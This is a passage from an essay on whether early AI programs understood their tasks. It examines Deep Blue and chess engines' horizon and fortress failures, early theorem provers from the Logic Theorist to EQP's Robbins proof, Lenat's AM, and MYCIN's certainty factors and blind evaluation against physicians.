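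After losing in 1996, the builders spent most of their time on the evaluation function. They increased the number of patterns from about 6,400, adding some to fix weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. They found more weaknesses when the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played test games against the machine. People chose and adjusted most of the values by hand, though one automatic tool showed that the values for the pawns sheltering the king were too low.

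Benjamin and three other grandmasters also compiled an opening book, a list of about 4,000 positions with prepared moves. When a position was not in the book, the machine could use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. The machine then gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with success. None of the openings the team had prepared specially for Kasparov came up in 1997.

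Hsu admitted he had known "close to nothing about chess" when he designed the chips, and he took the terms for scoring positions from chess books. Searle called the match a contest between Kasparov and a team of engineers. The engineers did build the machine, but even the grandmasters who helped them could not have found its moves reliably enough to beat Kasparov.

### Kasparov and the pawn

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match by 4 to 2. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

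In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov recalls that in that first game Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Taking the pawn would break up his own pawns and leave his king somewhat exposed. Kasparov saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but he sensed that it probably would. He thought he might have played the move himself, and he did not believe a computer could judge such long-term consequences.

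Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn it gave up six moves later, so for the machine the move was not a sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from his own.

The two reasons may have overlapped. Kasparov wrote that computers judge positions mainly by counting material, but the 1996 machine's evaluation function already included king safety and piece mobility. Even if his explanation is right, Deep Blue had a good reason for the move, perhaps a better one than his, because it had found how White would regain the pawn, while he had judged only that White probably would.

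Knowing how Deep Blue chose its moves helped Kasparov beat it. Later in the match, he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not use similar positions in its database, so it began to calculate and failed to find a good plan. Kasparov thought a human opponent would have wondered what he was up to, decided the change was meaningless and carried on. The method therefore matters even to someone who cares only about results, because two players who find the same move by different methods may choose different moves in another position.

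### Threats beyond the horizon

Programs that search to a fixed depth make a characteristic mistake, which Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. When a program is about to lose a piece, it may play moves that delay the loss until just after its search ends. It chooses these moves even if they give up material, because the loss of the piece then does not appear in the score. Berliner wrote in his 1974 thesis that anything the evaluation function cannot detect "does not exist" for the program.

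*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes one of Berliner's examples. Friedel, who later advised Kasparov on computers during the 1996 match, first published the article in German in 1983. White has a bishop that Black's advancing pawns are certain to trap. A program that looks three ply ahead finds that it can push a pawn on the other side of the bishop's diagonal, let Black capture that pawn, and then move the bishop to a square where nothing attacks it. Its search ends there, so it calculates that it has saved the bishop by giving up a pawn, but on the next move a black pawn attacks the bishop again.

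On the next turn the bishop is in danger again, so the program gives up a rook for a less valuable piece to delay the loss a second time. A person sees that the bishop is lost and that a pawn move in the centre changes nothing. The program has only the scores of the positions where its search stops, so it has no record of the threat lasting from one turn to the next.

The horizon effect can also lead a program to the right move. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) describes giving a chess puzzle by Leonid Kubbel to one of the best table-top computers of 1983. The solution begins with a surprising knight sacrifice and ends in checkmate. After an hour and a half, the computer settled on the sacrifice, which deeply impressed Friedel. Then one of his readers, Timm Deeg, moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had chosen the sacrifice only because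 it delayed the promotion of a black pawn beyond the depth it could search. Given a whole night to search, the computer went back to a losing move.

This example shows a distinction missing from Kasparov's question. The table-top computer and Deep Blue both made a strong move for a reason that a master would not have given, but only Deep Blue's reason supported its move. A bad reason counts against a claim to understanding, but a reason is not bad just because it is unlike a human one. Deeg discovered the difference without opening the table-top computer, by changing the position and watching what it did, so people who judge understanding by ability can make the same distinction.

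Deeper searches have made the horizon effect much harder to see. Friedel reports that any program of 2020 would solve Kubbel's puzzle in a second or two. Searching forcing lines further also helps, though Deep Blue's builders acknowledged that passing positions from the processors to the chips could still produce horizon effects.

### Locked positions

Deeper search helps less against a fortress, a position so locked that one side cannot win however much extra material it has. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, give an example in which White's knight can take Black's queen. All the leading programs of the time took it. A black pawn then takes the knight, leaving White with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. White could have won by leaving the black queen alone, moving the king up the side of the board and bringing the knight round to win a pawn.

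After the mistake, the program Rybka scored White as almost seven pawns ahead, and its score stayed within 0.06 of a pawn at every depth from 2 to 20 ply. Guid and Bratko realised that this lack of change was a clue, because in a position that is really winning, the score should rise as the program searches deeper and finds more progress. They tested Rybka and another program, Houdini, on 12 known fortresses, and the scores levelled off in every one.

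They also describe a simpler failure by an older version of Rybka, playing with a king and rook against a bare king. Most club players can win this ending by driving the king to the edge of the board. At search depths of 4 ply or more, the program gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, even if one was closer to checkmate than another. When it searched 10 ply ahead, it failed to win 19 of 100 games within the 50 moves the rules allow. When it searched only 2 ply ahead, the scores still differed and it won every game. Shannon mentions a 1914 machine by Leonardo Torres y Quevedo that always won this ending by following explicit rules. Rybka, the highest-rated program of 2006, could look much further ahead than that machine, but it sometimes had no measure of progress. Later versions did not have this fault.

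Engines still had trouble with fortresses some years later. *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) discusses a position from the Penrose Institute in which engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, although White can easily draw. The engines still defended perfectly as White, so the wrong score did no harm. In another position, White can draw only by giving away a bishop and then locking the pawns, but the engines chose a different plan and lost. Results also varied between engines. When Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue's opening book, set readers a fortress puzzle, one reader reported that Chiron 2 found the drawing move at once and scored the game as level, while another's copy of Stockfish put Black 3.5 pawns ahead. In 2020, Friedel still described a drawing puzzle by J. Hasek as a genuine challenge for engines.

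A reader of Friedel's article, commenting as JoshuaVGreen, gave a good reason to be cautious about concluding that people understand fortresses and programs do not. In a position that Paul Lamford composed in 1981, White can win despite seeming unable to break through. Green suggested that a person would probably call both this position and Illescas's a draw, while a computer would call both a win, so each would be right about one of them. He added that real fortresses are probably rarer than false ones, in which case the computer's mistake is the better one to make.

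The person can still explain why she expects a draw by pointing to the squares that the rook cannot reach and the pawns that cannot move. If she is wrong, someone can show her which of these claims is false. The old programs produced only a numerical score. Illescas had proposed much the same test as Guid and Bratko, and a program that used it would correctly identify more draws. But a score that stops changing is only a sign of a fortress and doesn't explain why the position is one. Whether the program needs that explanation depends on whether understanding a position includes being able to explain it or only playing it well.

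### Whether the critics moved the goalposts

When Hofstadter gave up the belief that chess requires thought, he also stopped ranking it with the arts. In an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, he called chess "cerebral and intellectual" but said it lacked the emotional depth of music and literature, which he thought required a soul.

Critics of this kind of response say that people redefine thinking whenever a machine succeeds. If they do, "thinking" comes to mean whatever machines cannot do yet. Shannon wrote in 1950 that a chess program might make us restrict our concept of thinking. Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future, who saw no need to fear Deep Blue, asked in the same article, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested the board game go, or filling in a tax form without provoking an audit. Programs have since beaten the best human go players.

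The charge is not entirely fair to Hofstadter. People had taken good chess as a sign of thought because every good player they knew of was a thinking person. Hofstadter then learned that there was another way to play good chess. He could stop treating it as a sign of thought without redefining "thought", just as someone who learns about sunbeds can stop treating a tan as a sign of a holiday without redefining "holiday". But his conclusion also assumes that Deep Blue's way of playing did not involve thinking, and its victory alone could not show this. He needed an argument that search is not thinking, and McDermott and Dennett had replies to the usual arguments for that claim.

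A critic is more open to the charge of moving the goalposts if he will not name anything that would change his mind. Hofstadter allowed that a machine might one day learn from experience and have feelings. He also said he would find it terrible if a computer wrote music or literature of artistic quality, but did not say whether he would then credit it with a soul or decide that music did not need one. Searle never moved the goalposts, because he had argued since 1980 that no performance could be enough to show understanding. That makes his view more consistent but harder to test.

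Defenders of machine thinking also adjusted their views. Simon called Deep Blue a thinker even though it relied on far more calculation than he had expected from his theory.

### What people supplied

Before a program can search for a chess move, someone has to represent the game in a form the program can use. Shannon gave each square a number: 0 if it was empty, 1 to 6 for White's pieces from pawn to king, and −1 to −6 for Black's. A position became a list of 64 numbers, and a move became a change in the list. Deep Blue's designers built the board into the chip as an 8-by-8 grid of circuits. They wired the circuits together to match how the pieces move, so the chip didn't have to compute the movement rules separately.

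People also decided what Deep Blue should look for on the board. It could discover that a certain line would open a file for its rook ten moves later, but not that open files were good for rooks. Players had learned this from centuries of games, and the builders took it from chess books. Human players also get most of their ideas from others, as Dennett pointed out in Kasparov's case. But a player who keeps losing with a rook on an open file can start to doubt the advice. Shannon thought the main weakness of a machine like his was that it would not learn from its mistakes, and that the only way to improve its play would be to improve the program. In 2017, the program AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, though people still gave it the rules and the aim.

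Programmers also set a chess program's goal as a number. Shannon made his computer play for checkmate by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other pieces together. If he had reversed the sign of the whole formula, the same program would have searched just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Deep Blue's team even made a table that adjusted the value of a draw according to the opponent and the state of the match.

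Deep Blue's team supplied the board, the features and the aim, but not the moves, and had to wait to see what it would play. Shannon had noted that a program's designer could in principle calculate every move it would make, but that this would take far too long. When the 1996 games showed that something was missing from Deep Blue's list of features, the program could not add it. The team had to do so by designing a new chip.

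## Theorem proving: can a proof be found without being grasped?

Players can disagree about how good a chess move is, but anyone can check line by line whether a proof follows from its axioms. When a program produces a correct proof, people need only argue about whether the program grasped what it had proved.

### Working back from the theorem

The Logic Theorist dealt with statements such as P and Q, combined by → ("if ... then"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"). It had five axioms from *Principia Mathematica*, including these three:

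1. (A ∨ A) → A
2. B → (A ∨ B)
3. (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A)

It also had some definitions, one of which allowed it to exchange P → Q for ¬P ∨ Q.

The program started from the theorem and looked for something that would be enough to prove it. Its simplest method was substitution, replacing the letters in a known result to see whether it became the theorem. If that failed, it could try detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form A → B and made A its new goal. It could also try chaining. To prove A → C, it looked for a known result A → B and made B → C its new goal, or looked for a known result B → C and made A → B its new goal.

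A proof of P ∨ ¬P, the law that any statement is either true or not true, can use all three methods. Replacing A with ¬P and B with P in the third axiom gives (¬P ∨ P) → (P ∨ ¬P), so by detachment it is enough to prove ¬P ∨ P. By the definition of →, this is the same as P → P. Replacing both letters with P in the second axiom gives P → (P ∨ P), so by chaining it is enough to prove (P ∨ P) → P. This is the first axiom with A replaced by P, which completes the proof.

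None of these steps depends on knowing what "or" means. The program only had to compare the shapes of formulas, but it used heuristics to choose which known result to try. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) compares these heuristics to methods people use to solve problems.

When Simon announced the program in January 1956, no computer had yet run it. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) recounts that Simon and Newell first tried out parts of it by hand, with family members and students acting as its components. Like the person in Searle's room, which Searle described more than twenty years later, a helper could carry out an instruction correctly without knowing what it contributed to the proof.

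In 1957, the program ran on the JOHNNIAC computer at the RAND Corporation and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. It failed on the other 14, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. For theorem 2.85, it found a shorter and more direct proof than the one Whitehead and Russell had published. The theorem states that if "P or Q" implies "P or R", then either P is true or Q implies R.

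Russell had already written to Simon on 2 November 1956 that he was willing to believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004). He wrote again in September 1957, and the archives' summary in *BRACERS Record Detail for 80427* (2011) says he was delighted by Simon's "proof-testing computer". That phrase understates what the program did, because finding a proof is usually much harder than testing one. But Russell's 1956 remark was about what a machine can do, and he could have made it without believing that the machine understood any logic.

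Shrager recently got the Logic Theorist running again, using a version published for teaching in 1963. It proved 16 of 23 theorems, with a limit on the effort it could spend on each. It proved that P implies ¬¬P, but not that ¬¬P implies P. Someone who sees that "not" turns true into false and false into true can see both results at once, since applying it twice changes nothing. The program had only formulas containing the sign, with no such account of what it means, and it failed to derive the second result from them within its limit.

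### Wang's mechanical procedure

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that proved the same theorems without imitating people. He describes it in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960). For statements like those above, his procedure always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

The program writes statements on either side of an arrow, ⇒. A line such as P, Q ⇒ R, S claims that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. It then removes the logical signs one at a time. A statement beginning with ¬ loses the sign and moves to the other side. An "or" on the right becomes two separate entries, while an "or" on the left splits the problem into two cases. Theorem 2.45, which states that if "P or Q" is false then P is false, takes four lines:

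1. ¬(P ∨ Q) ⇒ ¬P
2. ⇒ ¬P, P ∨ Q
3. P ⇒ P ∨ Q
4. P ⇒ P, Q

The last line must be true because P is on both sides. If someone gives the program the false claim that P ∨ Q implies P, it splits the claim into P ⇒ P and Q ⇒ P. The first is true for the same reason, but the second has no letter on both sides, so the claim fails when Q is true and P is false.

| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
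| The first 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved it in 12 minutes | Proved it in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Reported failure after 23 minutes | Proved it in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters in about 37 minutes, and spent all but three of those minutes reading input and printing results. Another of his programs took about an hour to prove about 85 per cent of the theorems in the next five chapters, which also involve "all" and "some".

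Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered and rejected mechanical methods. They argued that truth tables, which try every combination of true and false, do not give a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense, and that an automatic procedure for producing such proofs might need thousands of years for theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had compared their own procedure with a particularly inefficient one. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they seemed to have failed to kill it even with the knife. He saw no reason why his program's proof of 2.45 was less acceptable as a proof.

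Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair, and it is unfair as a comparison of psychological theories. The Logic Theorist's designers wanted to find out how people search for proofs, which Wang's program was never meant to show. But anyone who credits the Logic Theorist with a little understanding because it proved theorems must credit Wang's program with more. If the Logic Theorist instead deserves credit because it searched as people do, its 38 proofs are only indirect evidence of understanding, and a program that proved fewer theorems in a more human way might deserve more credit.

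Wang's program arguably even had the better grasp of "or" and "not". Each of its rules captures exactly what a logical sign contributes to the truth of a statement, and when a claim is false, the program can produce a case in which it fails. The Logic Theorist had no way to show that a claim was false. If we judge understanding by whether a program contains a structure that matches its subject, this counts in favour of Wang's program. But the subject is still very small. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky considered the theorems that machines were proving at the time undistinguished.

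### The triangle and its mirror image

Herbert Gelernter built a program at IBM in the late 1950s that proved theorems in school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from what it had to prove. It also used a diagram, which people supplied as a list of coordinates. If two lines had clearly different lengths in the diagram, the program didn't try to prove them equal. Pupils do much the same when they look at the figure before starting a proof.

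Many people know of the program through a proof that it probably didn't find. The proof shows that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. For a triangle ABC in which AB equals AC, the usual school proof draws a line from A that divides the triangle into two halves, then shows that the halves match. The proof associated with the program adds no line and instead compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. AB in the first equals AC in the second, AC in the first equals AB in the second, and the angle at A is the same in both. Two triangles with two equal sides and an equal angle between them match in every respect, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

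This proof appeared around 1960 as the work of a computer, and many people thought it showed that computers could be creative. Hofstadter used it as an example in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University, traced its history in *From Pappus to today* (published online in 2016). The article begins with a complaint that schools suppress children's creativity while researchers try to imitate it with machines. Part of the complaint is the question of why none of the millions of children who learned the usual proof seems to have found the simpler one.

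ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) summarises Deakin's findings. In 1981, The New Yorker reported that Minsky said he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". The Greek geometer Pappus had found it first, in about AD 320. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, imagined Euclid complaining that it had "too much of the Irish Bull about it", meaning that it sounded absurd. At least one schoolchild gave the proof in an examination, and the examiner marked it wrong.

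So no computer showed any creativity here, but Minsky's simulation shows why a computer would find the proof easily. To prove that two angles are equal, a program looks for congruent triangles that contain them. ABC and ACB name the same triangle, but they are different strings of letters, so the program can compare them like any other pair. People tend to miss the proof because they see only one triangle, and congruence seems to need two. A person who finds it has overcome this habit, which we rightly call insight. The program has no such habit to overcome, so people who admired the machine were judging it by the insight they would have needed themselves.

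### Resolution and the Robbins problem

In 1965, the logician Alan Robinson published a method of proof designed for machines. He observed that logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to see at once that it was correct. A computer doesn't need such small steps, so Robinson replaced the usual rules with a single, more powerful one, which he called resolution.

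A program that uses resolution assumes that the statement it wants to prove is false and looks for a contradiction. It first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, the program can cancel the two and join whatever is left. Suppose it has to prove that 12 + 1 is odd from three facts: every multiple of 4 is even, adding 1 to an even number gives an odd number, and 12 is a multiple of 4. The clauses are:

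1. ¬Four(*x*) ∨ Even(*x*)
2. ¬Even(*y*) ∨ Odd(*y* + 1)
3. Four(12)
4. ¬Odd(12 + 1)

The fourth clause denies the conclusion. If *y* is 12, it cancels with the second half of clause 2 and leaves ¬Even(12). If *x* is 12, ¬Even(12) cancels with the second half of clause 1 and leaves ¬Four(12). This cancels with clause 3 and leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the denial is false and 12 + 1 is odd.

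Unification means choosing the values of *x* and *y* that make two expressions match. It lets the program use general facts without trying every number. Robinson proved that if a set of clauses contains a contradiction, resolution can always find one, given enough time and memory. If there is none, the search may never end.

The program doesn't have to know anything about numbers. If you replaced "Four", "Even" and "Odd" with "Greek", "Human" and "Mortal", the cancellations would be the same. This is Searle's point about symbols. It also shows why mathematicians trust such proofs, since a valid argument works whatever its terms mean.

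The most famous success of this line of research came in October 1996, between Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had written a program called EQP, which applied similar matching methods to equations. It solved a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In that algebra, + can stand for "or" and *n* for "not". Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to give all its laws. Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

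*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

It is easy to check that the equation holds in Boolean algebra. The hard part was showing that only Boolean algebras satisfy all three equations. Robbins could not do it, and neither could Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, or his students. EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days.

The New York Times reported that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Mathematicians accepted it because it was short enough to check by hand, but it was unpleasant to read. Its lines contained long strings of nested *n*'s and brackets, and nothing indicated which step mattered most. Bernd Dahn and Louis Kauffman each reworked it for human readers, Kauffman using diagrams. They already knew the theorem was true and why each line followed from earlier ones, but they still wanted to understand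 the proof.

EQP's result answers the complaint that machines only proved easy theorems, but it doesn't show that EQP understood Boolean algebra any better than the Logic Theorist understood "not". EQP had far more computing power and much better methods for handling equations, but it could not have explained what its proof was about. Wang had predicted something like this when he wrote that the challenge was to find ways of "buying originality with plodding", and that machines might reach surprising results by taking turns people are not used to taking.

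### AM and misleading names

Proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Someone also has to come up with the concepts and decide which statements are worth proving. In the mid-1970s at Stanford, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM that seemed to do this. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics for changing concepts and rating how interesting they were. It proved nothing, but it arrived at numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

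Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation for this success in 1984. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and many of its discoveries came from small changes to these programs. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition about the first items leaves a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is very close to the idea of number. Lenat and Brown argued that Lisp is so well suited to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one. This happened less often as AM's definitions grew longer.

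In the same year, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticised Lenat's description of AM. They found that his accounts of how the program worked were inconsistent, and that some of the heuristics behind its best discoveries seemed too specialised to be general guides to research. In particular, the step to numbers appeared to depend on a procedure that had few other obvious uses. Lenat could also name AM's concepts and direct its search while it was running. A reader who sees that AM discovered "primes" will think of everything she knows about primes, including why they matter, but AM had only a test that picked out certain lists and a high score for interest.

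McDermott had warned of this danger in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). He complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the parts did what the names suggested. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He suggested that a programmer call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still persuade anyone that it had something to do with understanding.

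The Logic Theorist passes this test as a theorem prover. If every name in its code were changed, it would still prove 38 theorems, and its proofs would be just as valid. AM does less well. Without the names, its output would be a list of short programs and scores, and someone would have to work out which programs were mathematics. The discoveries still have some value, because the lengths of lists do behave like numbers. Joining a list of two items to a list of three gives a list of five. But most of the case that AM had discovered something important, as distinct from something true, came from people who already knew it was important.

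McDermott's warning is compatible with his later view that Deep Blue was slightly intelligent, because he did not base that view on the names IBM gave the machine's parts. The warning removes one bad reason for thinking that programs understand anything, but it does not show that they don't.

### What a correct proof leaves out

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that mathematicians work mainly to improve people's understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are one means to that end. He mentioned the four-colour theorem, which states that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand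 why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

Thurston had learned from his own career that correct results were not enough. As a young man, he proved one theorem after another about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He came to believe that his papers had given them proofs but not the way of thinking that had produced them.

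Someone who grasps the mirror-image argument sees that an isosceles triangle looks the same when flipped over, so everything on the left must equal its counterpart on the right. If all three sides are equal, she can use the same idea to flip the triangle about another corner and conclude that all three angles are equal. A pupil who has only memorised the lines of the proof also has a correct proof and can repeat it for triangle ABC, but may be lost when the triangle has other labels.

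The Logic Theorist had a little of this ability to carry something over. It added each theorem it proved to its known results and could use it in later proofs, which Shrager describes as learning in a sense. But it kept only the theorem, and how it had found one proof did not affect how it searched for the next. A mathematician who proves something by an unexpected trick will try the trick again, and often finds it more useful than the theorem.

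Thurston was writing about what people want from mathematics, so the fact that EQP's proof was hard for people to read doesn't show that EQP failed to understand Boolean algebra. But EQP had nothing else we could point to as understanding. It did not form a general picture of why the Robbins equation is enough, and it could not transfer an idea from this proof to a different kind of problem. People sometimes find proofs this way too. A student may manipulate symbols for a page and reach the required equation with no idea why it worked. We accept her proof without concluding that she understood it, so we have no reason to be more generous to a program.

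### What people supplied

The Logic Theorist's axioms and the order of its problems both came from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The order helped because *Principia* arranges its theorems so that earlier ones are useful in proving later ones, and the program could treat each theorem it had proved as a new axiom. The same theorems would have been harder for it to prove in random order.

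Wang's program used rules borrowed heavily from the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, who had found ways to build proofs in which no step is more complicated than the conclusion. Wang also moved each logical sign in front of the statements it joins so that the program could find it more easily. He then discovered that the later theorems were easier than anyone had realised. No general method can decide which statements about "all" and "some" are theorems, but every such theorem in *Principia* belonged to a simple class for which a method exists.

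People contributed a good deal to EQP's solution of the Robbins problem. Steve Winker, a mathematician who had worked with the Argonne group, had shown that the answer would be yes if every algebra satisfying the three equations also met one of several weaker-looking conditions. EQP proved that one of these conditions holds. McCune chose the settings for the eight-day search, and people had decided long before that the question was worth pursuing.

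Wang tried to get a machine to choose its own theorems. One of his programs combined logical signs and letters into statements, tested them, and kept the theorems that its rules did not class as trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems on tape. Wang was disappointed, because the rules were too crude and let too many trivial theorems through. Whitehead and Russell had needed only a little over 200 theorems for their first five chapters, and had chosen them for what they wanted to prove next.

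## Medical diagnosis: do expert-level answers show knowledge of disease?

Nobody can check a prescription line by line like a proof, and doctors can't always judge it by the result, because some patients recover on the wrong drug and others die on the right one. MYCIN's builders therefore asked specialists to judge its advice, and the specialists approved of it about as often as they approved of other specialists' advice. A program could earn this approval by knowing what an infection does to a patient, or by knowing only which drugs go with which findings.

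### How MYCIN reached its advice

MYCIN held most of its medical knowledge in production rules, if-then statements that it applied when their conditions held. The first version had about 200 of them, and by 1978 there were almost 500. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several in English, including one that amounts to this:

If the organism is Gram-positive, round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

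The Gram stain is a dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria into two broad groups. The number 0.7 is the strength an expert gave the rule.

Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards, a method programmers call backward chaining. Every consultation began with a rule for choosing treatment, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism that needed treating. MYCIN then searched for rules that could establish this. One applied to organisms that were causing significant disease. Another classed an organism as significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. MYCIN had no rule for working out where a sample had come from, so it prompted the physician for this information.

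The physician answered MYCIN's questions with a word, a number or "unknown". If MYCIN needed a laboratory result, it asked the physician first and used its rules only if the physician didn't have the result. If it needed something that doctors have to judge, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. It usually asked 50 or 60 questions before giving its advice.

MYCIN wrote its English by filling in templates. It printed "strongly suggestive evidence" for any strength of 0.8 or more, and "suggestive evidence" for strengths from 0.4 up to 0.8. McDermott's warning about misleading names applies because the wording sounds like a doctor's careful choice of words, although the number alone determined which phrase was printed.

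### Certainty factors

That number is a certainty factor, which runs from −1, when the evidence rules a conclusion out, to 1, when it proves it. Suppose the physician is sure about the stain and the shape of the organism but only fairly sure that it grows in chains, and enters 8 out of 10. MYCIN goes by the weakest condition, so it gives the evidence as a whole 0.8. It then multiplies this by the strength of the rule:

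0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

If a second rule also points to streptococcus and gives it 0.4, MYCIN closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.56 and 1:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same answer, since 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.6 is also 0.736. More supporting evidence brings the total closer to 1 but never past it.

The result is not a probability. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' review of the whole project, explains that the nearest equivalent in probability theory would be

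(*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*)),

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of a conclusion before the evidence and *P*(*h*|*e*) is its probability afterwards. If a test raises the chance of an infection from 20 to 60 per cent, this comes to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. But the experts also gave a rule a higher number when it would be dangerous to miss the disease. A high certainty factor could therefore mean that an infection was likely, or that it was unlikely but too serious to leave untreated. A doctor can tell a patient which of these she means. The builders would have preferred to keep the two apart, but found that the experts could not supply so many separate numbers.

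MYCIN also combined evidence as though each piece were independent. Ten rules that each contribute 0.2 bring the total to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, which is unreasonable if the ten findings are all signs of the same thing. Someone who knows why the findings occur can recognize that they overlap, but MYCIN could not, so the physicians who wrote the rules had to look for overlaps and adjust the numbers themselves.

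These faults did less harm than one might expect. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another of the team's reviews, reports that when Clancey and Cooper varied the certainty factors over a wide range, MYCIN's advice on the meningitis cases hardly changed. The content of the rules mattered more than the numbers attached to them, so any knowledge of disease MYCIN had must have been mostly in that content.

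### The blind comparison with physicians

The team tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two tests, on blood infections, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of its advice. The team had hoped for 90 per cent, but did not know how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer, and they seem to have judged it more strictly than they would have judged a colleague.

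*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third test that dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous forms. The team summarized each patient's condition before treatment and gave the summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received to the resulting prescriptions, which made nine human prescribers in all. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

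| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases approved by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Junior specialist | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
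| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65 per cent against the top specialist's 62.5 per cent, but that is only 52 ratings against 50. The two would have tied if one evaluator had changed his mind about one prescription from each. The evaluators were not consistent enough for such a small lead to matter. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that 37 of the 800 ratings conflicted with the same evaluator's other answers. In some cases, an evaluator had rejected a treatment identical to the one he had recommended himself. Any two evaluators disagreed on about four prescriptions in ten.

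The test is therefore good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for such cases about as well as the Stanford specialists, but not that it was better than the best of them. Its lead over the student is much more convincing. Ten cases are too few to show how often MYCIN would make a rare but serious mistake, though Yu and colleagues report that several hundred other cases had confirmed its competence.

MYCIN did not get its higher ratings by prescribing more drugs. In the three cases where it failed to get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted a second drug or a different combination. The treating physicians gave two or three drugs in eight cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

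MYCIN succeeded partly because it was thorough. Five of the seven missed infections in the table were failures to treat the same case of tuberculous meningitis. A subtle clue was that the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before going to hospital. Physicians have a saying that you have to think of a disease to recognise it, and MYCIN checked for every disease in its rules. This gave it an advantage over a tired or inexperienced doctor. But being thorough doesn't show that MYCIN knew what tuberculosis is, since a paper checklist also includes every disease written on it and nobody thinks it has that knowledge.

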